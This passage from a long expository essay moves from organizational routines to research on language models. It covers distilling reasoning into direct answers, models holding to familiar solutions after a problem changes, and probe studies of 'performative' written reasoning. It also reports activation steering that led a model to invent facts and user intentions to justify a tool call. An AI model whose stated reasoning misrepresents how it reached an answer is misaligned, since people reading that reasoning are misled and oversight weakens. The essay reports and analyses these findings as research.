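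*Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert's study of American newspapers, distinguishes resource rigidity, a failure to change what a firm invests in, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses those investments. When newspapers began to see the internet as a threat, they overcame resource rigidity by spending heavily on websites. But feeling threatened also led managers to tighten control and experiment less, and many of the sites largely reproduced the printed paper. Newspapers did better when they ran the website as a separate business and brought in outsiders.

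Gilbert compared a small number of organizations, which may have differed in other ways, so his study can't prove that separation caused the improvement. It does show that investing in a new technology is poor evidence that a firm has changed its routines. A newspaper could pay for a website and still keep its staff working to print deadlines.

### Routines that change in use

Other researchers think this picture makes routines look too fixed. Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguish people's general idea of a routine from each occasion when they carry it out. No two occasions are quite the same, so people have to adapt, and some of their adaptations become part of the routine. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005) draws on their work to argue that routines often take effort to perform and can be a source of change.

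Feldman gathered evidence over several years at the housing department of a large university. Its staff repeated the same tasks every year, such as moving students into their rooms and hiring, but they kept changing how they did them. They made some changes to fix problems from the year before, and others because they had succeeded and saw that they could attempt more.

These findings are compatible with the results of the card games. The housing staff saw what went wrong, could talk about it, and had a year to plan a better way, while the card players had none of these advantages. The bakers can also talk, but the second weighing never causes a visible problem, so they have little reason to discuss it. We should expect routines to adapt when their failures are obvious to the people performing them, and to persist when they only waste a little time.

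### Should people keep a rule they don't understand?

G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton advised refusing until the reformer can say what the fence is for. The manioc eaters would have been wise to follow this advice, which applies especially well to rules that guard against rare disasters. If a safety check prevents one accident every fifty years, a factory that drops it has about a 90% chance of avoiding that accident for the next five years, and its managers may conclude that the check was useless.

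Levitt and March also caution that an organization that changes its routines often may never use one long enough to learn whether it works, so its changes can amount to random drift. They suggest studying accidents that nearly happened, since real ones are too rare for people to learn much from, although imagining what could have happened can introduce its own errors.

Chesterton's rule is hard to follow when nobody knows why a routine exists. If the bakers had to explain why they weigh their dough twice before they could stop, they would never stop. They could instead test the second weighing without risk by comparing the two readings for a month. If the readings always agree, the second weighing is probably unnecessary. Like manioc processing, a factory's check against rare accidents has no such quick test, so Chesterton's advice is much stronger there.

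### Ignorance or interest?

People may also defend a routine because they benefit from it. Levitt and March note that an organization creates an advocate for a policy when it makes someone responsible for it. Advocates tend to blame a failure on the organization not pursuing the policy vigorously enough, while opponents take the same failure as proof that the policy was wrong.

Kaplan and Henderson list several rival explanations for why established firms struggle with new technology. Managers may fear that a new product will take sales from the old one, or the firm's detailed procedures may be too rigid. In *Inertia and Incentives*, Kaplan and Henderson argue that scholars have wrongly studied incentives separately from culture and ways of thinking. Economists, for example, have had trouble explaining why a firm whose incentives no longer suit its circumstances doesn't just change them.

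Routines kept out of ignorance need a different remedy from those kept out of self-interest. If the bakers weigh the dough twice only because they don't know about the old scale, telling them should be enough. If the bakery pays one of them extra to do the second weighing, he may object even if he knows about the scale, so the owner would do better to offer him other work at the same pay. Neither remedy helps in a competency trap, because people lack practice with the new routine, even though they may all know the facts and want the change.

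The person with a stake in a routine may also know the most about it. The baker who does the second weighing might object to dropping it because he wants to keep his extra pay, or because he regularly catches batches in which someone has forgotten the salt. The owner can find out which by asking to see the batches he has caught.

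## What happens when an AI system's deliberation is distilled into fast answers?

Bakery workers who fill in the two boxes on the form do the second weighing without being told the reason for it. AI developers do something similar on purpose when they train a language model to repeat conclusions it reached by reasoning, without repeating the reasoning. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of this method in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, whose title uses psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1). They described the process as compiling and compared it to the way a driver stops having to plan her route to work.

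### How deliberation becomes a training example

The model first reasons through each of a large set of questions several times, and the developers filter the results. For questions with short answers, Yu and colleagues usually kept the answer that most attempts agreed on and dropped the question if no answer had a majority, so they didn't need to know the right answers. They then deleted the reasoning and trained the same model to give each answer straight after the question.

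In one task, the model must join the last letters of the words in "Edgar Bob". With the slow method, the model restates the question in more detail and then answers the restated version. If six of eight attempts end in "rb" and two in "eb", the training example is the original question followed by the majority answer, "rb".

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to reduce a loss:

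*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer the developers kept, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives *y* straight after *x*. If training raises the probability of "rb" from 0.3 to 0.98, the loss falls from 1.2 to 0.02. The reasoning that helped to select "rb" does not appear in the formula, so training does not reward the model for reaching "rb" by the same reasoning.

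Developers can also train a model on the reasoning text itself, which has a different effect. If *z* is the reasoning, the loss becomes

*L* = −log *p*(*z* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The model now learns to write the reasoning and then answer with it in context, so it still deliberates on every question.

Context distillation instead removes an instruction from the prompt. Developers might put an airline's baggage rules before every question while the model generates its answers, then delete the rules and train the model on the questions and answers. Kalwar and colleagues credit the idea to a 2022 paper by Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong. The training examples may still contain reasoning, so the model can still reason before it answers, even without the rules in its prompt.

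Production compilation leaves the old rules in place, but distillation changes the parameters the model uses to reason, so it may also change the model's ability to reason.

### What compiled well, and what did not

Yu and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023.

| Task | Slow method | Fast answers before | Slow method's score | Fast answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining last letters | Restate the question, then answer | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
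| Tracking coin flips | Restate the question, then answer | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading hint | Rewrite the question without the hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two replies is better | Score each reply on several criteria | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School mathematics | Write out the steps | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The scores for judging are rates of agreement with human judges. The distilled judge needed 4 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the slow method needed about 2,100. On a second set of questions, unlike the ones it had trained on, the distilled judge agreed with human judges 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the slow method.

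Deliberation accounts for only part of the jump to 98% on last letters. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on a filtered set of its own fast answers, it reached 69.5%, so more than half of the gain required no restating. Filtering also helped, since the model distilled from the slow method scored 87.5% without it.

Distillation failed on mathematics, where the student scored only 7%. The slow method was chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. Errors in the training set can't explain so low a score, because 57% of its answers were correct and a student that had learned to answer as well as its training set would have scored about 57%. Yu and colleagues say only that mathematics needs a very different kind of reasoning, and leave open when distillation works.

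The differences in the table may depend on how many steps a task requires in sequence. Restating a question or removing a misleading hint changes how the model reads the question, and the answer may then take only a short step. In a mathematics problem, each step needs the result of the one before, and a model that answers at once has to fit them all into a fixed amount of computation. Coin flips also come one after another, but they allow a shortcut because the answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even.

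### Shortening the reasoning

Researchers have since tried removing the reasoning gradually. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes implicit chain of thought, in which developers train a model with all of its written steps and then remove more and more of them until it gives the answer directly. Models trained this way have learned to multiply long numbers, which they fail to learn from answers alone.

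The success of gradually removing written reasoning during training has not carried over to harder mathematics. In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, using reasoning from two stronger models. Gradual removal helped little, which they attributed to the reasoning's length and variety. When they instead cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens, the student model wrote more afterwards, which offset much of the reduction in tokens. The best short training material was the text the stronger models wrote after they had finished thinking. This text usually includes some working, so the student may have learned to reason briefly rather than not at all.

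The same doubt applies to the student that kept 92% accuracy on school mathematics with an eighth of its teacher's text. Kalwar and colleagues trained it to absorb all of the teacher's private reasoning, but its answers were still nearly 300 tokens long, enough for several lines of arithmetic. Before training, the same model scored 86% with its reasoning mode switched off, using about 260 tokens. Distillation therefore added about six percentage points to a model that could probably already work through the problems while writing its answers.

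On graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match, the fully distilled student wrote only about 70 tokens and scored 12%, compared with 29% before training, with its reasoning mode off. Students that absorbed between 30% and 70% of the reasoning did much better, beating the teacher by four or five percentage points while writing between half and two thirds as much as it did.

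How much a model can do without written steps also depends on the model. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that models already trained to reason at length could solve hard problems with very little text, while weaker student models gained little from such compact solutions. Yu and colleagues' 7% is therefore a result for one model and one method and shouldn't be read as a limit on AI systems in general.

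Other methods keep the intermediate steps but don't write them out in words. The model feeds its internal states back into itself several times before it answers. *System-1.5 Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) nearly matched the accuracy of written reasoning on school mathematics with about 92% fewer tokens, and *SIM-CoT* (2025) reports better results than written reasoning. These models still deliberate in a sense, but nobody can read the steps.

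### What does the student keep?

A student model that gives the right answers may have memorized them, may be carrying out the original reasoning steps internally, or may have learned another method that gives the same results. These possibilities are hard to tell apart until the model is given questions unlike those it was trained on.

A student model sometimes keeps the steps internally. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a model that learned long multiplication while the written steps were gradually removed from its training data. The model calculates the products of pairs of digits, stores them and retrieves them later, much as a person does on paper. A model trained in the ordinary way on the same task lacks these internal products.

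*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring pattern with counters. A counter works like a clock face with, say, three positions. The model reads up to 25 numbers, moves the hand forward by each, and reports where the hand ends up. Small models never learned this from examples that showed only the final position, but they learned it easily when the examples showed every intermediate position. They then also handled out-of-distribution sequences, which differed from the training sequences in that their numbers tended towards unusual totals.

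The researchers then removed the intermediate positions one at a time. Many models still gave nearly perfect answers on familiar kinds of sequence, but they became less accurate on unusual ones as more positions were removed. A model that was still moving the hand forward number by number would have had no trouble with unusual totals. Widening the models, which let them do more calculations in parallel, helped more than adding layers, which let them do more calculations one after another. Both results suggest that the models had found a shortcut that combines many numbers at once and works best on sequences like those in training.

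This loss is not inevitable. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer model can learn to determine whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of ones, first with written steps and then without them, and be right on every possible input. However, they gave that model part of the calculation ready-made, and they suspect that the counters go wrong in learning this part. In another experiment, they trained a model on a mix of examples with every amount of working and specified how much it should show. The same model could then answer at once or write out all the steps, so a model can learn the fast method without losing the slow one.

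How developers train the student also matters. *Masked Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati) compares two training methods, both of which the group also used in its graph-colouring experiments. In one, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's text, and in the other, it writes its own responses and learns from the probability the teacher assigns to each token.

| What the student learned from | Familiar graphs | Harder graphs, two kinds | School mathematics |
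|---|---|---|---|
| Copying solutions only | 88.7% | 11.4%, 26.2% | 0% |
| Copying half the reasoning and the solution | 95.1% | 60.2%, 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Feedback, absorbing all the reasoning | 11.5% | 10.5%, 10.6% | 87.0% |
| Feedback, absorbing half the reasoning | 97.0% | 75.5%, 89.9% | 90.8% |

The familiar graphs needed three or four colours and the harder ones six. The student that copied only solutions came close to its teacher on new graphs of the familiar kind, so it had not just memorized answers. But it did far worse than the teacher on the harder graphs, where the teacher scored 45% and 62%, and on school mathematics it wrote until it ran out of space. It had compiled a method for one kind of graph while weakening other abilities. Students that kept half of the written reasoning did much better on the harder graphs, however they were trained.

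### When a premise changes

Each of these tests changes the question, and the new question contains everything the model needs to answer it. The driver's problem was different, because she no longer used the fact that made her route right when she chose it. Suppose a model choosing a courier for a parcel reasons that only Swift delivers on Saturdays, and recommends Swift. Developers then delete the reasoning and train the model on thousands of such recommendations. If Swift later stops delivering on Saturdays and someone tells the model, will it change its recommendation?

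No published study appears to have distilled an AI system's deliberation into fast answers and then tested the system with changed premises. Researchers have done this kind of distillation, and they have changed premises after other kinds of training.

The closest experiments concern companies' rule books. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, trained a model on up to 30,000 worked examples of following a set of rules, with only a code name for the rules in the prompt. After training, it completed 36% of tasks under the hardest rules. When they changed some of the rules and stated the changes in the prompt, the trained model completed none of the tasks, however many examples it had trained on, while the untrained model completed 53% with the rules in its prompt. The training had not made the model worse at following instructions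 in general, since its score on a standard instruction-following test stayed at about 44%.

When Liu and colleagues also trained the model on the content of the rules, its score under changed rules rose to between 9% and 25%. All these results come from single runs. The examples also contained reasoning written by the researchers, so the model had learned to reason before acting. It still failed, possibly because its reasoning had itself become a routine.

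*Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the missing test because it includes models trained on answers alone. One set of rules specified how the model should respond to a picture, depending on what the picture showed, and another specified which software tool to use.

| Training | Picture rules, original | Picture rules, changed | Tool rules, original | Tool rules, changed |
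|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules in the prompt) | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| Answers only | 15.2% | 5.4% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| Reasoning and answers | 17.8% | 16.4% | 54.5% | 38.7% |

When the picture rules changed, the model trained only on answers fell below the untrained model, while the score of the model trained on reasoning barely dropped. With the tool rules, the model trained on reasoning lost more. Neither model had learned the original picture rules well, so there was little learned procedure to persist. The best model in the study, which was also trained by trial and error, scored 77.8% on the original picture rules and 59.4% on the changed ones. The answers for the picture rules came from a decision tree rather than a model's own deliberation, so this study is not the missing test either.

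Knowledge-editing researchers change a premise inside the model by adjusting its parameters to replace one fact, then check whether the conclusions that depend on it change too. If they change the name of Ann's brother to Tom, the model should also identify Ann as Tom's sister. If it can answer where Tom works, it should also be able to answer where Ann's brother works. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues (2024), as the first systematic test of these ripple effects.

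*SUIT* (2025) reports results for three editing methods on 100 edits from that test. Two of the methods got the edited fact right every time, even when the question used another name for the person. But all three got logical consequences, like Tom's sister, right only 19% to 26% of the time. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a higher average of 63% across all kinds of dependent fact, but the same edits also disturbed 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Even the correct answers may overstate the models' ability to infer consequences, because *PropMEND* (2025) found that in 32% of its test questions about consequences, the answer appeared word for word in the edit.

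These failures resemble Ben dialling Ann's old number after memorizing her new one. But the model may never have worked out the dependent facts from the fact that changed, since it could have learned each separately from text. Editing is also a harder test than telling the model about Swift in the prompt, where it can read the new fact as it answers.

To test this directly, researchers could tell the distilled model that Swift no longer delivers on Saturdays, then ask for an answer both at once and after time to reason. They could do the same with the original model to see how often it goes wrong without distillation. They would also need to count how many of the wrong answers were "Swift", because a model that recommends a courier at random has a different problem from one that is still following the old reason.

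## Do AI models stick to familiar solutions when the problem changes?

If a distilled model kept recommending Swift, it would resemble Luchins's students, who used B − A − 2C even when it gave the wrong amount. Researchers have gathered related evidence by giving ordinary language models many problems whose familiar solution no longer works. A model might stick to the familiar solution for at least three reasons.

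- Earlier parts of the conversation have set a pattern. This comes closest to Luchins's design, in which a few practice problems came just before the test.
- The model has memorized a similar problem, along with its answer, from its training text.
- Training has given the model fixed habits of reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts.

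A pattern set by a conversation disappears when the user starts a new conversation, but memorized problems and habits of reasoning remain because they are part of the model's parameters.

### Patterns set earlier in the conversation

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) came closest to repeating Luchins's experiment. It used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which a solver can shorten by ignoring the two 7s. In one condition, the models first did six sums that had no shortcut. A model with a mental set should then do the later sums the long way, so the researchers counted the steps in its correct answers. The count was three whenever they asked for step-by-step reasoning and one whenever they didn't, whichever sums came first. The count seems to have depended on the format of the prompt, and a model could write three steps with either method. With only six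 problems of each type and three models from 2024, the study is weak evidence on whether models form mental sets.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new facts arrive. Suppose Kitylus normally glow and Bo is a Kitylu. A model should say that Bo glows, then change its answer if it learns that Bo is an exception. The paper uses invented words like "Kitylu" so that models can't answer from memorized facts.

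On problems of this kind, GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 97% of the time when a new fact supported its earlier "yes", but only 3.5% of the time when the fact should have changed its answer to "no". In 95% of cases, GPT-5-mini recognized that such a fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the correct new answer in only 20%.

The models' errors may have had causes other than their earlier answers. GPT-5.1 failed so often that it may have misread the rules of the task, and it did much better on related problems about categories and subcategories. The order of the questions also mattered, since most of the models that Sadhu and colleagues retested were worse at revising their conclusions when they first had to say what effect the new fact had. Giving a model all the facts at once, in a new conversation, would help show whether its earlier answer caused the error. The study had no human participants,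 so it can't show whether people would do better.

Earlier output may also narrow a model's later ideas. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions each produced ten ideas for fitness products. The researchers assigned each idea three of 28 categories. People and GPT-4o both added about one new category with each idea, and the researchers concluded that both were fixated on their early ideas. But some repetition happens by chance, since ten random ideas would cover only about 19 of the 28 categories even if every category were equally likely.

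In their second, more informative experiment, they asked for ten short titles and then for revisions that made the ideas more different. This raised GPT-4o's rate from 1.02 to 1.35 new categories per idea, but didn't significantly change people's rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, was no less fixated than GPT-4o. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also found that prompts could make models' ideas more original, at least by automatic measures, although different models still produced similar ideas.

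### Problems the model already knows

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and 100 people on 30 riddles and on altered versions with the puzzle removed. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

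| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. To check for memorization, the researchers showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

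The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had no familiar answer to fall back on, so they were more like Luchins's control group than his practised students. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the altered riddles, so this rigidity isn't inevitable in a language model.

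*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) presents a similar test for medicine, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions called M-ARC. In one question, a drowsy patient is taking a drug that prevents blood clots, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain. This patient was born without a brain, but GPT-4o still answered that bleeding was possible.

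Five physicians averaged 66% on M-ARC, compared with 52% for DeepSeek-R1, the best model tested, and 48% for OpenAI's o1. Kim and colleagues designed the questions to exploit models' reliance on familiar patterns, which favoured the physicians. Stronger reasoning models have since matched physicians on the test.

A low score on M-ARC could also reflect a lack of medical knowledge. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 5,383 pairs of cases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first patient's symptoms but changes the decisive ones, so that a different disease becomes the right diagnosis. The researchers counted how often a model that got the first case right gave the same diagnosis for the second. They report that even leading models often did. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms altogether. GPT-5 was also one of three models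 that checked whether the altered cases pointed to the new disease, so it may sometimes recognize a diagnosis that it fails to reach by itself.

Models can also misapply a general method they know well. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed one condition in textbook problems so that the usual method no longer applied, and worked out in advance what wrong answer that method would give. The weakest of nine model set-ups failed 36% of the altered problems whose originals it could solve, and the strongest failed 3%. But on the clearest example of an approximation used outside its valid range, seven of the nine gave exactly the predicted wrong answer.

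In another problem from the same study, DeepSeek-V4-pro had to calculate how pollution would spread on a completely overcast night. It assumed that the air must be stable because it was night. This rule of thumb is plausible for clear nights, but it lacks a condition for cloud cover. Thick cloud keeps the ground from cooling as much, so the model should have treated the air as neutral.

### Habits of reasoning

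Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that models that reason at length often did worse on altered versions of familiar problems than models that don't. Their test, ReasoningTrap, contains 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle asks how many rabbits there will be if each pair keeps breeding, and normally leads to the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number never changes. One reasoning model rejected this as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and gave the usual solution.

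The researchers wanted to distinguish attempts that missed the change from attempts that recognized it but carried on regardless. They had another language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt took the change into account. Their main score is the percentage of correct answers among the attempts that did. If 80 of a model's 100 attempts take the change into account and 40 of those are correct, it scores 50%. The table shows this score for models with and without long reasoning. The AIME is an American mathematics competition.

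| Without long reasoning → with it | Altered AIME problems | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 59% → 49% | 41% → 39% |
| Qwen3-32B, two modes | 45% → 33% | 74% → 38% |
| Qwen3-235B, two modes | 46% → 24% | 74% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 55% → 49% | 66% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two modes | 59% → 50% | 70% → 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two modes | 58% → 57% | 80% → 66% |

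Many of these differences are uncertain. The test used only 34 altered AIME problems, and the margins of error for the first pair are about 7 or 8 points each way, so the ranges overlap. The score can also be misleading because it compares different sets of attempts. Across all attempts, QwQ-32B trails by only about 3 points on the AIME problems and leads by 8 on the puzzles. The Qwen3 results are much stronger. Long reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the puzzles from 68% to 37%, even across all attempts.

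Some of the problems may be faulty too. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) reused the test but removed items that were ambiguous or nearly identical to others, and kept 52 of the mathematics problems and 33 of the puzzles.

Jang and colleagues also measured how much of a model's reasoning resembled the familiar solution. They used software to compare the meaning of each paragraph with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. When reasoning models went wrong, the ratio tended to rise as they continued reasoning. The ratio is a rough guide, because a paragraph that mentions the old solution only to reject it might count as contaminated.

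The researchers saw three patterns in the failures. Some models kept reinterpreting a plain statement until it fitted the familiar problem. Others treated the change as the user's mistake. For example, one model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and took this for a typo. Others followed only part of their instructions.

A model is sometimes right to distrust the user, since people do misquote famous problems. The researchers therefore told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no errors and that it should follow the instructions. The best of three such hints raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33% to 45%, though the margins of error again overlapped.

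It is unclear how much of this rigidity comes from reinforcement learning. The two modes of Qwen3-32B share the same parameters, so a difference in what the model has memorized can't explain the gap between them. But long reasoning may give the model more chances to fall back on a memorized solution. Jang and colleagues say they did not identify which part of the training was responsible.

### Which source of rigidity matters for distillation?

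Examples in a prompt are the weakest comparison for distilled deliberation, because they don't change the model's parameters. Memorized problems are the closest comparison when developers train a model on answers alone, since in both cases the model learns to go straight from a question to an answer. However, a model usually memorizes a riddle's answer from text that people wrote, while in the kind of distillation that Yu and colleagues studied, it learns conclusions it reached itself and may still be able to work out again.

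Habits of reasoning matter more when developers keep the reasoning in the training examples, because the model can then learn a routine way of reasoning as well as a set of answers. This may have happened to the model that Liu and colleagues trained on a company's rules.

### Does more time to think help?

Jang and colleagues also cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. The scores again count only attempts where the model understood the problem.

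| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 54% | 31% |
| 6,000 tokens | 44% | 52% |
| 10,000 tokens | 40% | 58% |
| No limit | 33% | 75% |

More reasoning improved results on the original problems and worsened them on the altered ones, so a user who doesn't know which kind she has can't choose the right limit on reasoning in advance.

Reasoning helped more in other tests. In the study by Sadhu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points less accurate on facts that contradicted its answer than on facts that supported it. With extended reasoning, the gap shrank to about one point. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, had a 67-point gap on the same problems. Ran and colleagues found that reasoning made every model they tested less likely to wrongly use the familiar method, but did not eliminate the problem in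 any of them.

These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish two ways a model can use its reasoning. It can check whether the usual method still applies, or carry out that method more carefully and explain away any condition that doesn't fit. The chess players who missed the short mate also had time to think, but they kept looking at the squares for the familiar one. Letting a distilled model reason about couriers might likewise do little good if it compares Swift's prices without ever checking whether Swift still delivers on Saturdays.

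## Do the reasons AI models state match what produced their answers?

If a model wrote out a comparison of Swift's prices with those of other couriers and then recommended Swift, its choice may already have been fixed before it wrote a word, though a user would probably assume that the comparison led to it. Similarly, the chess players said they were looking for a shorter mate while their eyes stayed on the familiar one. A language model has no gaze to track, but researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token.

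### Reading the answer early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early in a model's reasoning they could predict its final answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which both reason at length, and tried three ways of predicting the answer from part of the reasoning.

- A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a model's activations. This one learned from thousands of answered questions which of the four options the model would eventually choose.
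- In forced answering, the researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once.
- A text monitor is another language model that reads the reasoning so far and judges which answer, if any, the first model has settled on.

The monitor shows what a careful reader could tell from the text. If the probe and forced answering correctly predict the model's answer long before the monitor does, the model is writing as though the question were open when its answer is already predictable. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

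The researchers found a lot of performative reasoning on MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall. The probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers summarized these results with a performativity rate, the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy changes and how fast the monitor's does. A rate near zero means the text and the activations reveal the answer at about the same pace.

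| Model | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On the recall questions, a probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answers early on, but for a related model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance. The larger model may have memorized answers that the smaller one has to derive, much as adults remember sums that children have to work out by counting.

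One recall question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

"Performative" may be too harsh a word for some of this. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still check it, and a model doing the same would produce the same probe readings. If the model is really checking, a failed check should change its answer, and sometimes one does. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for an older version. At the 38th step, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to the right answer.

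Such corrections seem to be uncommon on easy questions. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the model's accuracy on the recall questions with 68% fewer tokens.

### Does the written reasoning do any work?

DeepSeek-R1 expresses doubt less often when its activations strongly favor one answer, which suggests that the doubt isn't only for show. Boppana and colleagues had a language model label every step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. There were 20 such steps per thousand in responses where a probe reading the model's activations stayed at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 45 per thousand in the rest.

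Expressions of doubt are therefore partly informative. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that they occurred in confident responses at nearly half the rate found elsewhere. The timing was also inconsistent. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider soon after a sharp shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but not on the hard questions. GPT-OSS-120B tended to express doubt before the shift. A phrase like "wait, let me reconsider" is some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but it doesn't show that the model changed its answer at that moment.

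Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested the written steps more directly by deleting one sentence at a time and checking whether the answer changed. The answer changed 74% to 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks, but no more than about 15% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 on any task.

Reasoning can be useful even when the figure is low. Deleting a sentence from Kimi-K2.5's reasoning changed its answers to school mathematics problems only 1% of the time, yet the model scored 96% with written reasoning and 2% without it. It may have reconstructed the missing step from the surrounding sentences. For the same reason, the test can't show that a model had decided on its answer before it began to reason.

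### Decisions before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions at that earlier point in two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to use a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather. The researchers applied a probe to each model's activations after it had read the request but before it wrote any reasoning. When they compared a case where the model went on to use a tool with one where it didn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 90% of the time, for both models on both sets of requests.

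The probe became less accurate soon after the reasoning began, then recovered by the end. Its predictions before and after the reasoning agreed over 80% of the time. When they differed, either the model had changed course or the early prediction was wrong.

The researchers then tried to change the decision artificially, a technique called activation steering. They averaged the early activations from cases where the model used a tool, did the same for cases where it didn't, and took the difference, *v*. They then altered the activations *h* as follows:

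*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *v*

A positive *α* pushes the model towards using a tool and a negative one pushes it away. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of the push. Steering with a difference taken from an unrelated decision reversed none.

Reasoning before deciding did not make the models harder to steer. On one set of requests, steering Qwen3-4B towards using tools reversed 62% of its decisions when it reasoned first and 29% when it didn't. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song and that only the volume tool was available, so it should set the volume to 100.

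Two other language models compared the reasoning with and without steering. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the decisions on those requests that flipped towards using a tool, and in 53 of these the model had invented facts, settings or user intentions. Steering the model away from tools mostly led to long hesitation instead. The task may explain some of this difference. The model had originally declined to use a tool in all 58 cases, sometimes because the user had left out necessary information, so when steered into using one, it often had to make something up.

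These invented reasons resemble those given by people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected. But the experimenter in that study swapped the photographs after people had chosen, while Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering the model as it read the request and throughout its reasoning. Their experiment shows that this pattern of activations affects the decision, but not that the early decision was enough to determine the later one. Researchers could test that by steering the model only until it starts to reason.

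### The schoolbook account of addition

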